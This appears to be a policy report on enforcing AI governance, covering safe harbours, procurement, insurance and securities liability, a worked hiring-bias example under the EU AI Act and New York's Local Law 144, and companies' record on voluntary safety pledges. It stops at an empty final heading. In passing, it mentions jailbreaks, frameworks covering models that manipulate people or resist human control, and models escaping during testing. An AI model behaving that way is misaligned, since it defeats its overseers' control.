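Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to, for example, encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk-management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, but a certificate alone would not be enough, because the company must also have found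 the violation.

The Texas defence has limited value. Most of the bans require proof of intent, so a company that discriminates by accident may not need a defence at all. The defence also does not protect the company from claims under other laws, such as federal discrimination law. Federal officials can change what a company has to do to qualify, because the Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's profile.

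Colorado planned a broader safe harbour. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company that found and corrected a violation would have had a defence if it followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Colorado postponed the act to June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them correct data and ask for human review. It drops the general duty of reasonable care and the defence for following a named standard.

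Safe harbours give companies a practical reason to adopt a standard, and small firms benefit from knowing in advance what will protect them. But a company could qualify with good paperwork despite having a harmful product, much as the insurance-software company met its own lenient limit on bias. Nomads Vagabonds' *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an opinion article, makes a related objection to OpenAI's request that California accept compliance with outside frameworks in place of the state's own rules, arguing that the state would lose its independent power to enforce safety standards. A narrower defence that reduced penalties but still let victims claim compensation would keep much of the incentive.

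### Contracts, public buyers and insurers

If a code is written into a contract, the other party has to prove that the company broke a term to enforce it. To get damages, that party must also prove that it suffered a loss. The state can be the other party. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Hugging Face's users could not normally enforce that agreement because they did not sign it.

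The US government can also use the False Claims Act against its contractors. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The government has to prove that the falsehood was material to its decision to pay. In 2025 the defence contractor Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations under the Act. Raytheon had allegedly not followed the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts, including a NIST standard. A former employee had reported the problem and received a share of the money. The same approach would work for an AI standard, but only if the contract included it.

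Buyers can also push developers to weaken their rules. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Buyers can therefore use procurement to strengthen a voluntary code or to punish a company for keeping one.

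Insurers can refuse to pay if a company lied about its precautions. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber insurance policy because the customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. An AI developer that falsely claimed to follow ISO/IEC 42001 could lose its cover in the same way if the insurer had relied on the claim.

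Pressure from insurers is weakest for the largest risks. In 2026 American insurers gained access to standard wording for excluding generative AI harm from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to check how the company manages it. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four non-profit organisations against five AI developers.

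### Misleading investors

Companies with traded shares can also be liable if they mislead investors about safety. In the most common kind of private suit, shareholders must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that it was material, that the company knew it was false or misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that the shareholders lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can act without proving that any shareholder lost money.

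Courts usually treat a general code of ethics as too vague to support such a suit. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of the company's code, which he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not promise that everyone would follow it.

Specific claims carry more legal risk. The Brazilian mining company Vale told investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices on dam safety. In 2019 one of its dams collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about the dam's stability, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. A listed AI developer that falsely reported passing its own safety tests would face a similar risk.

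However, investor law protects shareholders, not the people an AI system harms. Companies can also reduce their liability under it by disclosing risks. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed available insurance, which made it harder for them to complain later that it had hidden the danger but did not make its models any safer.

### Do enforceable promises teach companies to promise less?

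Almost all these routes penalise a company for breaking a specific promise, so a developer that promises nothing avoids most of them. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to", or to remove a commitment altogether. Even a company's warnings can be used against it. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

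The frameworks rewritten since California passed SB 53 give this objection some support. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed the policy's commitment to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Separating the documents may have let Anthropic make ambitious voluntary promises without exposing all of them to penalties under SB 53.

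But the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change. Anthropic mainly blamed competition and the lack of government action. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, when hardly anyone could enforce such promises. The revised framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

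A company might promise more if its competitors did the same, but joint promises can expose companies to antitrust claims. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their public agreement to slow development illegally restrained competition.

A narrow promise that a company has to keep can still be worth more than a broad one it can drop at any time. The loss is greatest when the law lets a developer write both the promise and the exceptions. SB 53 limits this a little by listing the subjects a framework must cover and making developers explain changes, but it sets no minimum level of safety. New York's legislature tried to set one in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of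 critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed the ban.

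## What do the different rules demand of one hiring system?

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in Paris and New York use it to choose whom to interview. The software runs on another firm's general-purpose model. Before release, the company tests it on applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the software selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women.

The selection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 30% for men and 40 ÷ 200 = 20% for women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, which gives 0.67, so women in the test were selected at about two-thirds the rate of men.

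American employers often compare this ratio with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate suggests possible discrimination. If the men's rate stayed at 30%, the software would have to select at least 48 of the 200 women to reach that threshold.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues' study of New York's law on hiring software, describes it as a convention that shows when a gap deserves further investigation. The ratio can be misleading when the sample is small. Selecting 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women also gives a ratio of 0.67, but that could easily be luck. With 200 people in each group, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the software gave men and women the same chance of being selected.

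A low ratio does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination either, because an employer can try to justify it. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer in New York State would need specific evidence that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. French and EU law also prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination, but they set no fixed ratio.

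### Who has to act

Under the EU AI Act, the software company is the provider of this high-risk system and the Paris employer is the deployer. The firm that trained the underlying model is neither. The software company could not use the exception for systems that pose no significant risk, because that exception excludes profiling, and ranking people by their skills and experience almost certainly counts as profiling.

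New York City's Local Law 144 applies only to employers and employment agencies. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. The company therefore has no duties under that law, but its New York customers will probably ask it for data.

### Bias

Principle 1.2 of the OECD text says that AI actors should respect "non-discrimination and equality" and fairness, but does not specify how to measure them. Principle 1.4 of the ACM Code tells members to "be fair and take action not to discriminate", but sets no acceptable ratio.

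ISO/IEC 42001 requires more paperwork. Under clause 6.1.4, the company must have a process for assessing how its system could affect individuals, groups and society. The hiring software would narrowly pass if the company's own risk criteria allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points, like the insurance-software maker's, but it would fail if the company had adopted the four-fifths rule instead.

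Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" them. The company would have to find out why the software ranks women lower. The software may have learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men, or it may mark people down for career breaks. The Act contains no ratio that would guarantee compliance, and a regulator could reject the company's explanation.

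Local Law 144 has the most precise rules for measuring bias but demands the least about results. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer then posts a summary online. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

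The method of calculation can also hide the problem. For tools that score applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 104 of 200 men and 96 of 200 women do so. The rates are 52% and 48%, and their ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the 100 highest-scoring applicants could be 60 men and 40 women, and an employer with 100 interview slots would interview that group.

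### Human oversight

The OECD says AI actors should build in safeguards suited to the context, such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight". The ACM Code calls for a way to challenge decisions but has no specific clause on overseeing an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 covers oversight mainly in the Annex B guidance, which suggests human reviewers with the authority to override a system.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the company must design the software so that people can understand its limits and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who sees only the top 100 names cannot consider a good applicant in 150th place. The company should therefore let recruiters open the rest of the list, and the employer should give them time to review it.

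Local Law 144 does not require human oversight, and involving people in the decision can take an employer outside the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give equal weight to the ranking and work experience may therefore need no audit. The AI Act would still apply to the same arrangement in Paris, because a ranking can influence recruiters even when they make the final decision.

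### Telling applicants

Under OECD Principle 1.3, applicants should know that AI is involved and, where feasible, get an explanation of the result. Principle 1.6 of the ACM Code, on privacy, calls for policies that let people understand what data a system collects and how it uses them. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves more to the company, which must determine what information it owes to users and other interested parties. The company's users are the employers, so an applicant might never receive any information from it.

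Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Rejected applicants also have a right to an explanation under the Act. The company must give employers clear instructions, including, where appropriate, how well the software performs for particular groups. These duties start in December 2027, but applicants in Paris already have some protection. French labour law requires employers to tell candidates in advance which recruitment methods they will use, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

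In New York, the employer must give notice at least ten business days before using the tool and list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. Applicants can request another selection process, which DLA Piper describes as a right to opt out. However, Wright and colleagues point out that the employer does not have to provide one unless a different law requires it, for example because of a disability.

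| | OECD AI Principles | ACM Code | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed | All AI actors | ACM members | Any organisation that adopts it | Software company and employer | Employers and employment agencies |
| Bias | Respect equality and fairness | Act to avoid discrimination | Assess effects and apply the company's own criteria | Examine data for bias and reduce it | Yearly independent audit, with no minimum ratio |
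| Human oversight | Build in a capacity for it | No specific rule, but some route to redress | Guidance suggests reviewers who can override the system | People must be able to override the ranking | None |
| Telling applicants | Tell them about the AI and, where feasible, explain results | Let people understand how a system uses their data | Work out what information to give and to whom | Notice, and an explanation on request | Notice ten business days ahead |
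| Evidence needed | No set form | No set form | Risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability | Technical documents, test results, logs | Public summary of the audit |
| Who checks | Usually nobody | ACM, after a complaint | Outside auditor, if the company wants a certificate | National authority | City consumer and worker protection agency |
| What follows a breach | Criticism | At worst, expulsion | Loss or refusal of the certificate | Orders, withdrawal from the market, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day |

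### Where one piece of work is enough

A good test report would help the company follow most of these rules. It should record which version the company tested, where the applications came from, how many people from each group the software selected, and what the company did about the gap between groups. The company could use the report in its ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment, its technical documentation under the AI Act and its instructions to employers. An ACM member on the team could use it to show that the software was not ready for release.

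The New York audit needs separate work because the company cannot audit itself. The auditor must have no financial stake in the result. Several employers that use the same software can pool their data, but Wright and colleagues note that each has to contribute some of its own.

The two cities differ more in the data available on race. The New York audit uses US race and ethnicity categories, which many US employers already ask applicants about. French employers rarely hold such data because French law tightly restricts collecting them. The company may therefore have a racial impact ratio for New York and nothing comparable for Paris. The AI Act's narrow exception for bias testing could help fill that gap.

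US federal law forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by sex or race, so it may be illegal for the company to correct the ratio by adding points to every woman's score or setting a lower pass mark for women. A safer approach is to remove a criterion that disadvantages women and has little to do with the job. Suppose the company stops penalising career breaks for everyone, and the software now selects 54 men and 46 women. The selection rates are 27% and 23%, and the ratio rises to 0.85.

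That would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and probably the company's own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. The company would still have to monitor the software in Paris after selling it, and the employer in New York would still need a yearly audit.

### How Local Law 144 failed to bind

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. That autumn, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a determined applicant might.

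The students found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. The result was similar among the 267 employers that were hiring in New York City at the time, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices. The sample consisted largely of businesses that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to restaurants or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent after receiving one.

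The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether an employer complied with the law or broke it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

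One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs in order to comply with the law. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour, though it led the employer to avoid the software rather than make it fairer.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

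An employer that expects no inspection may find it cheaper to break the transparency law than to publish evidence of bias. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, although the law does not say whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advert. A published ratio of 0.67 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth far more.

Inspections were rare. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to Hoodline (2026), the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. This was partly the city's fault. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY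 State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing.

The agency had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its claim about non-compliance is unconvincing, since it had missed most of the potential violations in documents it had already examined.

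The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to make more use of the city's technology experts. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, although the Comptroller thought the law allowed this. The refusal matters because applicants can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them the employer uses it.

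Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, says that under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decision-making a priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. But as of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law 144.

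### Mobley v. Workday

Older discrimination laws could apply to the software company even though Local Law 144 does not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

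The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it (Holland & Knight, 2025). In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers if they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, which is the kind of harm an impact ratio of 0.67 measures.

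In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective action on age discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

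In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring further claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Both requests are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, because each employer chose which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that is correct, a rejection alone is weak evidence that AI played any part. The plaintiffs' expert could not calculate the effect on older applicants, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include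 ages. A New York bias audit would not have measured that effect either, since Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

The case now depends more on private plaintiffs. The federal employment-discrimination agency supported Mobley in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue on their own. To stay in the age-discrimination collective action, they have to show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, which is hard if the employer never told them it was using the software.

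## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

The largest AI developers have made two sets of safety promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most have kept the easier promises, such as publishing a safety framework. But by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous.

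### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. Test their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, using both staff and outsiders
2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments
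3. Protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. Publish their models' capabilities and limitations
7. Research the risks that AI poses to society
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and answered them for each of the 16 companies. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. They counted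 only evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which anyone who steals them can run without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three available points.

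The highest average score, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images. This overstates the companies' performance, because half of them did not develop models that produce such content and many of those got the points automatically. The eight companies that did develop such models averaged 84%.

### What the scores can and cannot show

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because Wang and colleagues measured disclosure and, apart from the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security could score zero on model weights because it withheld details that might help thieves. Some of the 16 companies develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, because for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had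 published enough to earn the point.

The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something counterproductive, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter reading.

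A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

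The commitments may have led to the creation of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for sharing safety information. The second commitment called on companies to set up or join such a body, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in the same month they signed, though they may already have been planning it.

Companies could also keep a promise while achieving little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article published a year after the first companies signed, examined the rewards they offered for reporting vulnerabilities. Google, Microsoft and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. The commitment was worded so loosely that these programmes arguably satisfied it.

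### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. The signatories included most of the leading American developers and companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below that level. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below that level.

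Under the same text, companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as the companies publish the changes and their reasons. This covers the promise not to develop or deploy, so a company can weaken its framework and still claim to have followed the procedure agreed in Seoul.

According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Nine met the February deadline, while xAI had only a draft. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

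The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The group complained that even the better frameworks had vague risk thresholds.

Some frameworks also lacked the most important element, conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025, including those of later signatories Nvidia and the start-up Magic. Only eight set such conditions. The other four were from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all original signatories that had promised not to develop a model if they could not control its risks. Amazon, Naver and xAI did set conditions for halting deployment, but a dangerous model can cause harm before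 release if someone steals it or it escapes during testing.

The most regular assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators:

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
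| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

Two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had not signed the Seoul commitments. The institute found that some published frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker with the power to stop a release.

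The letter grades are less reliable than these findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share that view. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less evidence about them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers add their own safety controls. That may explain part of a low grade, but not a company's failure to publish a framework it promised.

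### Late and missing safety reports

Several companies have released models without the testing or information that outsiders expected. They usually answered that the promise did not cover the case.

In 2023 four leading developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet allowed this testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

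OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its release in May 2024 but squeezed the tests into a week. According to Transformer, one insider told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the insider said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The White House commitments required testing but did not specify a duration.

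Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental, although the public could already use it. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google insisted it was keeping them. The commitments include publicly reporting models' capabilities and limitations but set no deadline, so both sides could defend their reading, though a report is much less useful after the public has started using the model.

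In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This explanation is more convincing than Google's, because the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's current best, and OpenAI already had models more capable than GPT-4.1. But OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, and it doesn't need outside approval.

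xAI's case is clearer because the company set its own deadline. According to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May. The date passed without any comment on the company's official channels. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and it published the final framework only in August.

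Anthropic has reported some of its own failures. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one set of safety tests three days later than its policy required, and said the delay posed minimal risk. The breach was trivial, but outsiders could not have discovered it without Anthropic's help, so a company that reports no failures may have done better than Anthropic or much worse.

There are also signs that developers as a group have become less open. Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score in its annual transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Part of the overall drop occurred because the researchers changed their criteria and added four companies that all scored poorly.

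### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Companies can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit, so it is possible to compare their early promises with later ones:

| Company | Early commitment | Later weakening or condition | Later strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | 2026: no general duty to pause; a duty to delay depends on Anthropic's lead over rivals | Regular risk reports, some with outside review |
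| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if its risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | 2025: safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Separate reports on whether safeguards work |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put work on hold, or add other protections, if a model becomes dangerous too early | 2025: adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures | Manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company |

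Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the strictest. Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more powerful ones. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a model in some circumstances, but only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

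Anthropic had made a narrower change in May 2025. Its policy required stronger security for models that could help people make biological weapons. Eight days before releasing the first model it applied those protections to, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Outsiders could not tell whether the company changed the requirement because it was unrealistic or to avoid breaking it.

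OpenAI allows itself to relax a safeguard because of a rival only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the decision publicly and judges that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies.

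Google DeepMind has broadened its framework the most. Version 3.0, from September 2025, covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale or resist human control. But since February 2025 the company has warned in the framework that its measures may protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had also weakened its pledge to pause. Its reviewers said such changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", and the institute called on Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse them.

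The companies' main argument has some force. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Two developers might both prefer a slower race, but if only one slows down, it loses customers and staff while the dangerous technology arrives almost as soon. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could therefore seriously harm the company that keeps it and achieve little.

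But if a company may lower its safeguards because a rival has done so, its promise lapses when it matters most. A developer is under the greatest pressure to release a dangerous model when a competitor is about to do the same. If every company has this exception, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Each company also judges for itself whether the exception applies.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development under certain conditions, but none of the companies offered to slow or pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the conditions were that several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

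Developers have also abandoned promises about military work. After protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but removed the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also moved from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic did keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon demanded that it drop them.

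### Practices that spread without a law

There has also been progress. In August 2024, METR found only three frontier safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were nine more. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the ten days before the Seoul deadline, when neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice existed. The timing strongly suggests that the Seoul promise led them to write a framework, or at least to write it sooner. The EU AI Act may have contributed, because companies knew that its duties on the most capable models would begin in August 2025.

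By December 2025, all 12 frameworks described safeguards for deployment and some way of holding the company to its policy, and 11 covered the security of model weights. No developer had published such a framework in 2022, so companies' written policies have changed substantially, but it is harder to establish how much their behaviour has changed.

Labels for AI-generated content are easier to check because they are in the product. Many companies that make images or audio now follow a shared technical standard for recording where a file came from. They had commercial reasons to agree on one, since a label is more useful when other companies' software can read it. A company gets no such benefit from pausing a model.

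Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can spread costly practices too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. After a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Voluntary measures could plausibly spread this way, especially when researchers are scarce, but the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story. This approach also works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

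Outside supervision may be one such practice. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators examine its safety practices permanently. Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work and that a White House accord now recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's training delay

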